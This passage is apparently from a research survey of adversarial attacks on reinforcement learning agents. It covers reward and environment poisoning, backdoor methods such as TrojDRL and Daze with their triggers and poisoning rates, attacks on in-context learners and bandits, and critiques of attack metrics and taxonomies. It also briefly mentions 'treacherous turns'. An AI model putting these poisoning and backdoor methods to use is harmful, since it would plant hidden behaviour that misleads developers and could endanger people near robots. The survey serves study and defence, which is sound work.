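In most later work, the attacker controls something other than the observations. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) divides attacks on standard reinforcement learning into reward poisoning, action poisoning (changing the agent's action before it takes effect) and broader environment poisoning. Backdoors combine several of these changes with a hidden trigger.

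| Attack | What the attacker changes | Typical goal | Typical budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward poisoning | The rewards that the victim receives | Make a chosen policy look best | Total change to the rewards |
| Environment poisoning | How actions lead to new states, and sometimes the rewards | Make a chosen policy the best one | Size of the change to the environment |
| Backdoor | Observations with a trigger, and often rewards or actions | Normal behaviour until the trigger appears | Share of training steps altered |

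Changing the rewards or the rules removes the main obstacle to policy induction, since the victim's own search for reward now leads it to the attacker's policy. Rakhsha, Radanovic and colleagues (2020), in *Policy Teaching via Environment Poisoning*, state the goal as

ρ(π†) ≥ ρ(π) + ε for every other policy π

where ρ is the average reward per step in the poisoned environment and ε is a safety margin, not a limit on pixels. The attacker knows the original environment but not the victim's learning algorithm.

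Checking every alternative to the target policy π† is impractical, because even ten states with three actions each give 59,048 alternatives. Rakhsha and colleagues prove that it is enough to check the policies that differ from π† in a single state, and there are only 20 of those in this example.

They also show how large a change to the rewards is sufficient. For each such rival, it is the sum of the rival's advantage in average reward and the margin ε, divided by the share of time the rival spends in the state where the two policies differ. A state the rival rarely visits therefore needs a larger change. If the rival earns 0.1 more per step, the margin is 0.05 and the rival spends 10% of its time in that state, the attacker can lower the reward for the rival's action there by 0.15/0.1 = 1.5.

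The way to measure the size of an attack depends on how the victim learns. If the victim plans from a complete description of the environment, the attacker changes that description once, and the largest single change is a natural measure. If the victim learns by acting, the attacker has to keep making changes, so Rakhsha and colleagues average their size over time. The attack succeeds if the share of steps on which the victim departs from the target policy π† shrinks towards zero.

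In their setting, an attacker who changes rewards can always make π† optimal. Doing so by changing the rules is harder and sometimes impossible, but it may be more realistic. In inventory management, for example, an attacker might influence supply and demand more easily than the company's profit formula. A follow-up paper, *Policy Teaching in Reinforcement Learning via Environment Poisoning Attacks* (Rakhsha, Radanovic and Devidze, 2020), lets the attacker change both rewards and rules.

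### When reward poisoning fails

Reward poisoning always works in that setting because the attacker can adjust the reward for each action in each state separately, by any amount. *When Can You Poison Rewards?* (Aguilar Escamilla, Hong and colleagues, 2026) studies a victim whose rewards depend linearly on a set of features, so changing the reward for one action can also change it for others.

If the target action's features are exactly halfway between those of two other actions, its reward is always the average of theirs, so the attacker can't choose weights that make it beat both.

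Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues turn this into a general test. The attacker looks for false reward weights that give the largest gap g such that

Q†(s, π†(s)) ≥ Q†(s, a) + g

for every other action a, in every state that π† visits. Q† is the Q-value under the false rewards. The rewards for the target actions must stay unchanged, and the weights must stay within a fixed limit. The attack is possible on a limited budget if and only if the largest g is positive.

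"Limited" here means that the total change to the rewards grows more slowly than the number of training episodes. This is possible because the attacker changes rewards only when the victim departs from π†. As the victim learns that departing earns less reward, it does so less often, and the attacker changes the rewards less. If g is zero or negative, the environment is resistant to the attack, even when the victim uses an ordinary learning algorithm with no defence.

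They tested the rule on three simulated control tasks. The target policies were to drive Mountain Car up the opposite hill, run HalfCheetah backwards, and hold a pendulum sideways. An agent is unlikely to learn these policies just because its training has gone wrong, so they are a much better test of induction than losing at Pong. The victim adopted the attacker's behaviour in 97% to 100% of cases where the rule predicted that an attack was possible, and the attack failed in 88% to 93% of cases where it predicted resistance.

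The tasks aren't linear, so Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues first trained a network to find features that make them approximately linear. Different training runs produced different features, and the same task could appear vulnerable in one run and resistant in another. A resistant result therefore doesn't guarantee that the original task is safe.

### Backdoors

A backdoored agent plays normally until a trigger appears in its observation. *TrojDRL* (Kiourti, Wardega and colleagues, 2019) planted backdoors in actor-critic agents that played six Atari games. The trigger was a 3 × 3 patch of pixels in the top left corner of the latest frame.

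The attacker wanted the agent to score about as well as a normal one on clean frames, and as badly as possible when the patch was present. The patch also had to have little effect on a normally trained agent. This check shows that the training created the weakness. The 2017 induction experiment lacked this kind of comparison.

In the targeted attack, the attacker adds the patch to a few training frames. On half of them, the attacker forces the agent to take the target action and sets the reward to +1. On the other half, the attacker forces a different action and sets the reward to −1. Without these penalties, every patched frame would bring a reward of +1, so the critic would learn to value patched frames highly whatever the agent does, and the target action would have no advantage. A weaker attacker, who can't change actions, sets the reward according to the action the agent chooses.

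The targeted attack by Kiourti and colleagues needed to poison only 20,000 of 80 million training states, or 0.025%. Percentages like this can mislead when the victim learns from a fixed dataset. *CS-GBA* (2026) reports a backdoor that alters 5% of such a dataset, half the share used by an earlier attack called BAFFLE. In a dataset of one million steps, 5% would be 50,000 steps, more than the 20,000 states Kiourti and colleagues poisoned.

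Other attackers limit their poisoning to chosen steps. According to *When Backdoors Meet Partial Observability* (2026), BadRL selects the states that most influence the victim's learning, while SleeperNets chooses what to alter after an episode ends. The paper's own method, DGBA, poisons decision-critical states and uses a printable trigger, which was tested on a real wheeled robot.

According to *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), the programme's evaluation team had some early success with simple backdoored agents, but mixed results when it moved on to teams of agents and to "treacherous turns", in which an agent behaves well at first and later changes its behaviour.

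### A backdoor that leaves the rewards alone

The attacker in Kiourti and colleagues' work needs access to the victim's rewards. *Beware Untrusted Simulators* (Rathbun, Lin and colleagues, 2026) removes this requirement. Its attacker supplies the simulator in which the victim trains, but the victim computes the rewards separately, so the attacker can't see or change them.

The Daze attack occasionally adds a trigger to the observation. If the agent responds with the target action, the simulator returns the same state without the trigger, and training continues normally. If the agent does anything else, the simulator replaces its choices with random actions for several steps. Random actions usually earn little reward, so the agent learns to take the target action whenever it sees the trigger.

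Rathbun and colleagues prove that, if random actions are never optimal, the best policy in the altered simulator always takes the attacker's chosen action when the trigger appears and is also optimal in the normal task. Neither their attacker nor Behzadan and Munir's changes the reward function, but theirs controls what happens after the agent acts, so it can make any other response to the trigger lead to lower total reward.

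The table shows how often agents took the target action when the trigger was present. In each case, the attacker had added the trigger to 1% of training steps.

| Attack | Uses rewards | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Reacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daze | No | 92.4% | 94.1% | 98.5% |
| TrojDRL | Yes | 20.3% | 25.6% | 65.5% |
| SleeperNets | Yes | 3.3% | 7.5% | 0.0% |

Without the trigger, the agents trained under Daze scored about 6% below normal on HalfCheetah and somewhat above normal on the other two tasks. The comparison probably favors Daze, because Rathbun and colleagues had to adapt the other two attacks, which were designed for discrete actions. In four Atari games, where no adaptation was necessary, Daze succeeded 97.6% to 99.9% of the time and SleeperNets 100%.

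The backdoor also worked after transfer to real robots. With the trigger in view, one robot accelerated into another at an intersection, and a robot delivering a ball turned sharply, crashed and dropped it.

### Victims that learn while in use

In-context reinforcement learning agents keep learning while in use, so the distinction between training-time and test-time attacks, which assumes that learning has stopped by then, doesn't hold for them. A Decision-Pretrained Transformer (DPT), for example, trains on many tasks, after which its weights stay fixed. It then learns each new task from a record of its recent actions and rewards, which it receives as input. An attacker who falsifies the rewards in that record can corrupt the learning without changing the weights.

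*Robust In-Context Reinforcement Learning Under Reward Poisoning Attacks* tests this on bandits, tasks where the agent repeatedly chooses between options with unknown average rewards. Each bandit had five options, with averages between 0 and 1. The attacker aimed to minimise the true return and could falsify 40% of the rewards. A penalty discouraged shifts whose L2 norm over the five options exceeded 3. Subtracting 3 from the best option's reward on 40% of the steps would lower its apparent average by 1.2, enough to make it look like the worst.

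The defence, AT-DPT, trains the transformer and a group of attackers together. The table shows regret, the reward lost over 500 steps compared with always choosing the best option. Each attack was trained against the learner in its row.

| Learner | No attack | Under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Thompson sampling, a standard method | 8.7 | 94.3 |
| A method designed for corrupted rewards | 15.8 | 82.5 |
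| DPT | 11.5 | 59.4 |
| AT-DPT | 13.0 | 24.2 |

The protection depends on the type of attacker used in training. Against an attacker that adapts to the agent's past choices, AT-DPT's regret rose to 88.1. Training against adaptive attackers reduced this to 37.1, but raised regret to 21.3 when there was no attack.

*An Adversarial Nested Bandit Approach for Neural Contextual Bandits* (Telikani and Gandomi, 2026) presents AdvBandit, an attack that perturbs what the victim observes. The victim is a contextual bandit, which receives a description of each option before choosing, as a recommendation system does. AdvBandit alters these descriptions so that the victim picks the option with the lowest estimated reward. The victim then learns from that option's reward paired with an altered description.

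Like Behzadan and Munir's attacker, this one builds a stand-in for the victim and updates it as the victim learns. It has less access than theirs, because it sees only the descriptions and the victim's choices, not the rewards. It also has a budget that limits how many rounds it can attack. The attacker scores each round by the lowest of three weighted ratings, for the chance of success, the likely damage and the chance of escaping detection. For example, with 200 attacks left and 4,000 rounds to go, it attacks only if the round's score is in the top 5% of those seen so far.

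Telikani and Gandomi define the budget as the total size of the perturbations, but their algorithm, AdvBandit, subtracts 1 for each attacked round, whatever the perturbation's size, so in practice the budget limits the number of attacks. With 200 attacks in 5,000 rounds, AdvBandit caused 2.8 times as much regret as earlier methods. On data from the review site Yelp, 77% to 79% of its attacks succeeded against two standard learners, and 53% to 58% against two designed to resist corruption.

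## What counted as a successful attack over whole episodes?

Judging whether an attack succeeded against an agent that has finished training can be as hard as judging a policy induction attack. The 2017 and 2018 papers used six main measures of success, and an attack can do well on one but badly on another.

| Measure | Example | What it shows | What it can hide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of steps at which the victim takes the attacker's chosen action | Behzadan and Munir; Tretschk and colleagues | Control over single decisions | Whether those decisions matter |
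| Mean return | Huang and colleagues | Total reward lost | Uneven results, and harm that the reward doesn't count |
| Lowest attack rate that matches the uniform attack | Lin and colleagues | How sparse an attack can be | The use of hindsight to set the threshold |
| Arrival within a set distance of a target | Lin and colleagues | Ability to steer the victim | Arrivals by chance, and small differences that matter |
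| Reward for the attacker's goal | Tretschk and colleagues | Progress towards that goal over many steps | Reward the victim would have collected anyway |
| Gap between training curves | Behzadan and Munir | Worse performance during training | Chance differences between runs, and whether the damage lasts |

### Control over a step and control over an episode

Tretschk and colleagues used targeted FGSM against eight victims. It induced the chosen action in 49% to 61% of attempts on three of them and 86% to 95% on the other five. Only those five came close to agents trained for the attacker's reward.

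An attacker is less likely to force every action in a longer sequence. If each attempt succeeded independently, an attacker with a 90% success rate per action would force ten chosen actions in a row about 35% of the time. At 55%, this would happen only 0.25% of the time. A failed attempt often matters less in Pong, because a paddle that moves the wrong way can move back.

Tretschk and colleagues also tuned FGSM for the step-level measure, using the perturbation size that induced the chosen action most often rather than the one that earned the most centre points. Another size might have induced the chosen action less often overall but induced more of the actions that direct the ball, so the comparison may understate what FGSM could do.

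Duplicate actions also complicate the count. Pong's six joystick actions have only three effects, so a victim can take a different action from the one the attacker chose and still move the paddle as the attacker wanted. Counting this as a failure understates the attacker's control. The victim would also sometimes have chosen the attacker's action without any perturbation, so counting those steps as successes overstates the attacker's control.

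Behzadan and Munir measured step-level success on 100 stored observations at a time. These observations came from ordinary training, so they may include few of the situations that an attack creates, such as a paddle stuck at the wrong end of the screen. With a sample this small, 100 successes out of 100 are also compatible with a true success rate of about 97%.

An attacker does not always need to control a large share of the steps, either. Kos and Song did serious damage with well-timed perturbations to about a tenth of the frames.

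*WMAttack* (2026), which searches automatically for strong attacks on agents that use a learned model of their environment, calculates the two kinds of success separately. One number is the share of decisions at which the victim's action changes. The other is the relative loss of return,

D = (J_clean − J_adv) / (|J_clean| + 1)

where J_clean and J_adv are the expected returns without and with the attack. The search then combines both numbers with the attack's running time and variability into a single utility score, so an attack can gain credit for changing many actions that do no harm.

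D is also hard to compare between games. It is 1.9 for a Pong agent whose score falls from 21 to −21, but just under 1 for an agent whose score falls from 1,000 to 0 in a game without negative scores, although both have lost as much as they can.

### Steps per game, steps per ball

Lin and colleagues' figure of 25% is a share of the steps in an episode. Sun and colleagues, who developed the critical point attack, instead counted the Atari steps needed "in one life cycle", which in Pong seems to mean one point. Their figures support this reading, since six perturbed steps made up 9.0% of the total in Pong, which implies a total of about 67 steps. Twenty-one points of that length would last about 1,400 steps, close to the 1,250 frames that Kos and Song's figures imply for a whole game.

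The critical point attack perturbs two steps per point in Pong. An agent loses a game when it concedes 21 points, so the attack needs 42 perturbed steps per game. The strategically-timed attack perturbs six steps per point, or 126 per game, which is about the same as the 120 perturbations that Kos and Song used with their value threshold. The critical point attack therefore still needs the fewest.

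Percentages of return cause a similar problem. Huang and colleagues reported that an attack with ε = 0.001 often reduced performance by 50% or more. In Pong, where scores range from −21 to 21, a fall from 21 to 10.5 would be a 50% loss measured from zero but only a quarter of the full range, and the agent would still be winning comfortably.

Choosing β after seeing the results, as Lin and colleagues did, also favours lucky results, because some values will produce a low return partly by chance. Sun and colleagues also used their results to identify suitable thresholds for the critical point attack. It worked with a threshold Δ of 9 to 56 in Pong and 23 to 43 in Breakout, and worked best at about 0.82 in TORCS. An attacker in a new game would have to find a suitable value by trial and error, and the final count doesn't include the perturbations used in those trials. Choosing the threshold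 on one set of episodes and measuring the attack on another would remove the bias towards lucky results, but the attacker would still need the trials.

### When the score can't fall any further

In tests by Sun and colleagues, PA-AD reduced DQN agents to the lowest possible score in every episode of Pong, RoadRunner and Tutankham, so these results can't show whether another attack is stronger. The lowest possible score also makes it hard to compare victims, as in He and colleagues' Pong tests of four learning algorithms.

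A smaller budget can separate attacks that look equal at a large one. Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *ARB4WM*, tested agents at several budgets and averaged the results by measuring the area under the curve of return against ε. (They are a different group from the one that developed SA-RL.) Their normalised score is

nAUC = area / [(ε_max − ε_min) · C]

where C is 1,000 for one set of control tasks, whose scores run up to about 1,000, and 1 for another set, which they measure by success rate. A higher nAUC means a more robust agent.

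An average over budgets doesn't show at which budgets an agent fails. A mediocre agent that scores 500 at every budget gets an nAUC of 0.5. So does an agent that scores a perfect 1,000 when it isn't attacked but whose score falls in a straight line to 0 as the budget increases.

Zhang and colleagues call the measure "clean-normalized", but C is the same for every agent, whatever the agent scores without an attack. On the first set of tasks, the Dreamer agent averaged 943 without an attack and Dreamer-Pro averaged 859, so even an attack with no effect would give Dreamer the better robustness score, 0.94 against 0.86. They report the clean scores, so a reader can allow for this. They also average over one-step and ten-step attacks, so good results against the weaker attack can partly hide a collapse under the stronger one.

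One of their tests perturbs only the first half of an episode, so the second half shows whether the agent recovers. A single total for a fully attacked episode can't show this. They found early perturbations especially harmful to these agents, which carry memory from one step to the next.

Few episodes may score anywhere near the mean return, which can also make it misleading. In RoadRunner, DQN agents under the lowest-Q attack averaged 5,765 points with a standard deviation of 12,331. Since scores can't be negative, most games must have ended well below the average while a few ended far above it. The attack seems to have cut the score sharply in most games and largely failed in the rest. Someone worried about a single disastrous episode would need to know how often each outcome occurred.

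### Baselines and sample sizes

The unattacked score isn't always a sufficient baseline. In Seaquest, SA-RL reduced a DQN agent's return from 10,650 to 8,152, but random noise within the same budget reduced it to 8,177, so training the attack added almost no damage.

A targeted attack needs a baseline for the attacker's goal as well. Tretschk and colleagues' victim agents collected about 100 centre points without an attack, so a total of 100 under attack would have meant no success. In the driving tests in *Sharpening the Spear*, the baseline was close to zero. The drivers crashed in at most 2% of episodes without an attack, so nearly all the crashes under attack were due to the attack.

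One way to allow for the baseline is to calculate

(reward under attack − baseline reward) / (reward of an agent trained for the goal − baseline reward)

which gives 0 for no progress and 1 for full success. In Yamabe and colleagues' experiments, for example, their imitation attack made a drawer-closing robot earn 1,556 points for opening the drawer, about 33% of what a specialist earned. Random noise already produced 841 points. With noise as the baseline, the attack achieved only 18% of the possible gain.

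Sample sizes also differed widely. Huang and colleagues averaged ten episodes per result, while the PA-AD tests used 1,000 for Atari and 50 for simulated robots. Sample size matters most when two attacks have similar results. In Pong, an A2C agent averaged −13 under PA-AD (standard deviation 6) and −11 under a version of the best-action attack that uses momentum (standard deviation 7). With 1,000 episodes for each attack, the standard error of the difference is about 0.3 points, so the 2-point gap is clear. With ten episodes each, it would be about 2.9 points, and the gap could easily be chance.

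Running more episodes against the same victim doesn't show how well an attack would work on another victim, even one trained by the same algorithm. This matters most for attacks during training, where each result requires a full training run. Behzadan and Munir compared the reward curve of one attacked DQN with that of one unattacked DQN. Two unattacked agents can also learn at different speeds, so a second unattacked run would have given some idea of how much their curves differ by chance.

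Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues checked whether the trained victim showed a specific behaviour, such as running backwards, rather than using curves. They had considered measuring the difference between the victim's policy and the target policy, but found it too volatile. The victim also learns the target policy only approximately, even when an attack works. Their approach suits behaviours that are easy to recognise, but they acknowledge that it can be hard to decide whether a complex behaviour has appeared.

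### Resilience and robustness as separate measures

Behzadan and Hsu (2019), in *RL-Based Method for Benchmarking the Adversarial Resilience and Robustness*, proposed measuring how many perturbations it takes to ruin an episode separately from how much harm a fixed number can do. They start from adversarial regret, the victim's return without an attack minus its return under attack. From this they define two quantities:

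- Resilience is the smallest number of perturbed steps that causes the greatest possible regret. A higher number is better for the victim.
- Robustness is the greatest regret that an attacker can cause with at most δ_max perturbed steps. Here a lower number is better.

To separate the fragility of a policy from the ease of fooling its neural network, the benchmark assumes that every perturbation works. A DQN attacker observes the state and the victim's intended action, then either does nothing or makes the victim take the action with the lowest Q-value. The attacker loses 1 point for each perturbation. When the episode ends, it receives the maximum possible score minus the victim's score. The victim's results are averages over further episodes with the trained attacker.

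Behzadan and Hsu tested the method in cart-pole, with episodes of up to 500 steps. The greatest regret they observed was 492.

| Victim | Perturbations per episode, no limit | Regret, no limit | Regret with five perturbations |
|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 6.95 | 491.2 | 462.5 |
| PPO | 7.72 | 490.5 | 268.2 |
| A2C | 8.71 | 488.2 | 224.0 |

The results support measuring the two quantities separately. The agents' resilience differed by fewer than two perturbations, but five perturbations reduced the DQN agent's reward about twice as much as the A2C agent's. The choice of limit also matters. Behzadan and Hsu also tried a limit of ten but learned little from it, because seven or eight perturbations were enough to ruin an episode.

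Resilience in cart-pole depends largely on the task. A regret of 492 leaves the victim with 8 points, so the pole can fall in about eight steps. To make it fall that fast, the attacker has to interfere at almost every step. The attacks perturbed seven to nine steps, which is less than 2% of a normal 500-step episode but 74% to 81% of the shortened episodes. The definition also doesn't account for attacks that do nearly as much harm with fewer perturbations. Against DQN, five perturbations caused 94% of the greatest regret.

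Behzadan and Hsu noticed that their attackers mostly perturbed early steps. They argued that this contradicts Lin and colleagues, who they said assumed that attacks work best near the end of an episode. But Lin and colleagues' preference function can select any step, and in an episode of only about ten steps, the early steps are also close to the end.

The five-perturbation results are less certain than the others. According to the pseudocode, an attacker that exceeds the limit loses 5 points for each extra perturbation. Against A2C, a few extra perturbations could raise the regret by more than 200 points, so the attacker had a strong incentive to exceed the limit. Behzadan and Hsu seem to have taken their figures from moments in training when the attacker was using about five perturbations.

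Because the benchmark assumes that every perturbation works, it also can't measure how well agents resist perturbations. Tretschk and colleagues' three OpenAI agents resisted FGSM better than the other five, but their scores here would not reflect that. Such a benchmark can show how much damage wrong actions would do, but a separate test has to establish whether an attacker can cause those actions within a given ε.

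### Different meanings of regret

Later papers also report regret, but they don't all compare the victim with the same thing. *World Models as Adversaries* (2026), which trains planners for driving, defines it as

regret = J(reference planner) − J(current planner)

where J is a planner's score and both planners face the same attack. Suppose a planner scores 90 without an attack and 50 under attack, while the reference planner scores 55 under that attack. Behzadan and Hsu's regret would be 40, but this one would be 5.

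Comparing two planners under the same attack helps to separate a bad planner from a difficult traffic scene. The variance of the regret across scenes is

Var(J) + Var(J_ref) − 2 Cov(J, J_ref)

Difficult scenes tend to lower both scores, which makes their covariance positive. If the covariance is more than half the variance of the reference planner's score, regret varies less between scenes than the tested planner's own score does. But regret is near zero when an attack makes both planners crash, so it is better for comparing planners than for judging how dangerous an attack is.

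In bandit problems, regret is the reward a learner loses compared with always choosing the best option. A learner has some regret even without an attack because it has to try the other options first. In *Robust In-Context Reinforcement Learning Under Reward Poisoning Attacks*, the DPT learner's regret was 12.1 without an attack and 15.1 when an attacker changed 10% of the rewards at random. An attacker that adapted to past choices raised it to 60.2, which is 48.1 more than without an attack. The 95% confidence interval for that result was ±18.5 over ten repetitions, so small differences between learners are unreliable.

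### Harm that the reward doesn't count

Some attackers want to make a victim unsafe without making it perform badly. *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems* (Fan, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) measured this with a safety cost, which rises when the agent breaks a rule such as a speed limit. The attacker learns from 20 recorded episodes of safe behaviour and never uses the victim's network to compute a perturbation.

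In a driving simulator, the attack raised the average safety cost from 0.01 to 11.93 per episode but barely changed the return, which went from 256.5 to 246.7. In a task where a drone flies along a corridor, a larger budget raised the cost from 8.68 to 256.14 and also raised the return under attack, from 829 to 964. A ranking based only on return would therefore list the most dangerous of these attacks as the weakest.

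The safety cost in the driving task counted only the steps at which the car exceeded 10 km/h, so a cost of 11.93 means about 12 such steps in an episode of up to 1,001. Collisions and leaving the road ended the episode but added no cost, so an early crash could make a car look safer by this measure.

Similarly, in a task where a drone flies in a circle, the cost per step rose from 0.092 to 0.264 as the budget grew, and the share of episodes that ended early rose from 4% to 94%. At 0.264 per step, an episode that ends after 100 steps has a total cost of about 26, almost the same as the 27 that the smallest budget caused over nearly 300 steps. Fan and colleagues therefore report the total cost, the return, the rate of violations per step and the share of episodes that end early.

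*Sharpening the Spear* also reports several measures, including the collision rate, the driver's average reward and the average number of perturbations. It combines the collision rate and the number of perturbations into a weighted score called attack efficiency. The weights determine whether an attack that causes more crashes scores higher than one that needs fewer perturbations, so choosing them requires a judgement about the attacker's priorities.

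For tests on a real wheeled robot, Fan and colleagues changed the cost so that leaving the track early could no longer reduce it. They divided the track into segments of 300 steps and counted every step with a speed or turning violation, plus every step the robot missed because it had left the track. The attack drove the robot off the track in 17 of 19 segments, with an average cost of 65.2% of the steps. Without an attack, the robot never left the track in 20 segments, and the cost was 9.0%. About half of that 9.0% came from setting the turning limit at the 95th percentile of the robot's normal turning rate.

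## How were these attacks sorted into classification schemes?

From 2018, surveys sorted attacks on agents mostly by when the attack happens, how much the attacker knows and which part of the system the attacker changes. They gave less weight to the attacker's goal over an episode and the choice of which steps to attack, although these set the new attacks apart from attacks on classifiers.

### Behzadan and Munir's threat model

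Behzadan and Munir, who invented the policy induction attack, wrote an early survey, *The Faults in Our Pi Stars* (2018), that sorted attacks by three kinds of goal taken from computer security. An attack on confidentiality reveals the agent's reward function, training method or policy. An attack on integrity makes the agent learn or carry out the wrong policy. An attack on availability prevents training from converging or stops the agent from responding to changes around it.

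Attacks were also divided by phase (training or test time) and by which part of the system the attacker interferes with. Most of the examples involve a self-driving car.

| Part attacked | Example |
|---|---|
| Environment | Rearrange obstacles on the road |
| Sensors | Blind the cameras with lasers |
| Reward signal | Fake the GPS signal, if the reward depends on the distance to the destination |
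| Experience memory | Break into the replay memory between training sessions |
| Actuators | Replace the action that the agent chose |

This scheme separates what the attacker knows about the agent from what the attacker knows about the environment. An attack is white-box or black-box depending on the attacker's information about the agent, such as its weights. Knowledge of the environment, such as the rules of Pong, determines whether the attacker can predict what will happen next and plan a series of perturbations.

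Behzadan and Munir's table of published attacks leaves out much of this detail. It sorts them only by phase, by white-box or black-box access, and by three targets: the observation, the real state and the reward. The same cell therefore contains the strategically-timed attack, which perturbs selected steps; the enchanting attack, which lures the victim to a chosen state; Huang and colleagues' attack, which perturbs every frame; and Tretschk and colleagues' attack, which makes the victim pursue a different reward. Adding the three goals wouldn't separate these attacks, because they all make an agent depart from its policy and so count as attacks on integrity.

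Classifying attacks by the knowledge of the environment they require would separate Lin and colleagues' two attacks. The strategically timed attack needs only the victim's preferences between actions, while the enchanting attack also needs a model that predicts future frames.

The table lists policy induction as a training-time, black-box attack on observations. The attacker perturbs observations, but much of the lasting damage depends on the perturbed frames entering the replay memory, which the threat model treats as separate from observations. "Black-box" is also a loose term for an attacker who knows the victim's reward function and learning algorithm. The review describes the network's architecture as known to the attacker in one place and unknown in another.

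Even an attack's phase is open to dispute. The table also lists the 2017 policy induction paper under test-time attacks, and Behzadan and Munir call it the first report on test-time vulnerabilities, though Huang and colleagues had claimed to be first. Behzadan and Munir's claim rests partly on experiments with networks saved at intervals during training, so it depends on whether those networks count as finished.

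### Two meanings of "targeted"

Li, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Security Matters*, surveyed attacks on machine learning in general. (They are a different group from the one that developed the learned timing attack.) They start from a 2006 scheme by Barreno and colleagues, which has three dimensions:

- Influence: a causative attack alters the training data, while an exploratory attack only probes the model's behaviour.
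- Specificity: a targeted attack concerns one input or a few, while an indiscriminate attack accepts any error.
- Security violation: an integrity attack causes false negatives, such as malware that gets past a filter. An availability attack causes so many errors of both kinds that the system becomes unusable.

Li and colleagues add the distinction between white-box and black-box attacks and point out that "targeted" has changed meaning. Barreno and colleagues used it for attacks on particular inputs, but in deep learning it usually means that the attacker wants a particular output.

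Whether an attack on an agent counts as targeted also depends on whether one looks at a single step or a whole episode. The strategically-timed attack is targeted at the step level, because it selects particular inputs and tries to make the victim take its least preferred action at each one. Over the whole episode it is untargeted, because any outcome with a low return will do. The enchanting attack is targeted at both levels, because it induces planned actions to reach a chosen state.

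Another distinction has the same problem. Li and colleagues call an attack "least-cost" if it seeks the smallest perturbation that succeeds, and "constrained" if it maximises its effect within a fixed limit. Lin and colleagues' Carlini–Wagner perturbations are least-cost, but their formula for the whole episode minimises the return within the step budget Γ, so it is constrained.

Li and colleagues don't apply these categories to agents. They discuss reinforcement learning separately, near the end of the survey, and cover Huang and colleagues' attack and both of Lin and colleagues' attacks, but not policy induction. Policy induction would be causative by the survey's definitions. It is harder to say whether it violates integrity or availability, because false negatives and false positives have no clear equivalent in a game like Pong.

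### Sorting by the part attacked

In *Challenges and Countermeasures for Adversarial Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020), Ilahi, Usama and colleagues sorted attacks by whether the attacker perturbs the state, reward, action or model. They believed this was the first classification by component, although Behzadan and Munir's table already had separate columns for observations, states and rewards.

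The next table shows where each survey puts the three test cases.

| Survey | Strategically-timed attack | Enchanting attack | Policy induction attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behzadan and Munir | Test time, white-box, observation | Test time, white-box, observation | Training time, black-box, observation |
| Li and colleagues | Described but not classified | Described but not classified | Not discussed |
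| Ilahi and colleagues | Test time, white-box, state | Test time, white-box, state | Training time, black-box, state |

Ilahi and colleagues' "state" category covers perturbed observations, changes to the environment, tampered training data and false sensor readings. It contains 21 of the 28 papers in their summary table, so the main division leaves most attacks in one group. Ilahi and colleagues also report a 70% success rate for Lin and colleagues' two attacks together, though only the enchanting attack achieved that rate.

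Ilahi and colleagues describe an agent's task in terms of states, actions, rewards and transition probabilities (the rules that determine what happens after each action), and write that an attacker can target any of the four. But their scheme has no category for attacks on transition probabilities. Its "model" category refers to the agent's trained network, which an attacker may copy or alter. Rakhsha and colleagues' attacker can change the transition probabilities as well as the rewards, yet the summary table lists the attack only under rewards.

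The same table lists the TrojDRL backdoor only under "state", although its attacker also changes rewards and, in the stronger version, actions. The later Daze backdoor would be even harder to classify, because it works through both the observation and the simulator's rules.

Knowledge needs finer categories too. Ilahi and colleagues define grey-box attackers, who have partial knowledge of the victim, but their table offers only "white-box" and "black-box". They also describe work by Huang and Zhu on attackers who falsify the costs that an agent learns from. Huang and Zhu distinguish four attackers by what they know at a given time:

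- an omniscient attacker has all the information up to that time
- a peer attacker knows what the agent knows, but not the transition probabilities
- an ignorant attacker knows only the past costs
- a blind attacker knows nothing

All four could mislead the agent into learning a policy the attacker chose. These categories suit attacks during training better than a single label, because the attacker can learn more as the attack goes on.

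Behzadan and Munir also list Kos and Song's attack under training time, while Ilahi and colleagues correctly list it under test time.

Despite these problems, the schemes helped researchers see which attacks nobody had tried. In 2018, Behzadan and Munir described attacks on actuators and on confidentiality as unexplored. Two years later, Ilahi and colleagues cited examples of both. In one attack on confidentiality, Chen and colleagues used a classifier to identify a victim agent's training algorithm from its actions, then trained a copy of the agent by imitation. An attacker can use such a copy to craft perturbations for the original.

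### Timing and step budgets

None of these surveys sorted attacks by timing or step budget. Behzadan and Munir came closest by giving the attacker a budget B with two possible parts. B_p limits how many pixels the attacker may change at each step, and B_f limits the attacker to perturbing one in every B_f frames.

Lin and colleagues' Γ limits only the total number of perturbed frames, whereas this frequency limit also forces the attacker to spread them out. In a game of 1,250 frames, Γ = 125 and B_f = 10 both allow 125 perturbed frames, but only Γ lets the attacker use them all in a row. Kos and Song's weak schedule of one perturbed frame in ten meets the frequency limit, but their stronger value-guided attack would break it whenever it perturbed two neighbouring frames.

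Behzadan and Munir also describe a measure by Ogunmolu and colleagues that charges the attacker for disturbances instead of capping them. The attacker's reward is

c − ζg

where c is the cost to the victim, g is the size of the disturbance and ζ is its price. A high price makes it best for the attacker to do nothing. According to the review, the policy's robustness is the inverse of the smallest ζ at which the attacker causes unacceptable harm. "Largest" would make more sense, because lowering the price only encourages the attacker to do more. The measure would then show how cheap disturbances must become before an attack is worthwhile.

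Ilahi and colleagues name "attack frequency" as one of four ways to classify adversarial examples, but they explain only the other three. They cover limits over time in their descriptions of individual attacks. For example, Yeow and colleagues developed two attacks that change an agent's actions. The myopic attack has a separate limit at each step, while the look-ahead attack has limits that link different steps, so the attack can be planned across steps. The look-ahead attack did more damage and worked well with limited resources. Ilahi and colleagues list both under "action", so their classification doesn't show this difference in limits.

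### Attacks without a perturbation

Attackers usually can't edit what the victim observes, as Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) point out in *Adversarial Policies*. This is a more basic objection to any scheme that assumes they can. Pedestrians and other drivers can affect a self-driving car's camera image by moving, but they can't add noise to chosen pixels or make a building disappear. A trader can send orders to an exchange but can't alter the record of other traders' orders.

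Gleave and colleagues tested whether an attacker could defeat a victim just by controlling its opponent in a game. They used simulated robots that observe their own joints and the positions of their opponent's. The victims were ready-made agents trained for 680 million to 1,360 million steps against earlier versions of their opponents, a method meant to make them robust.

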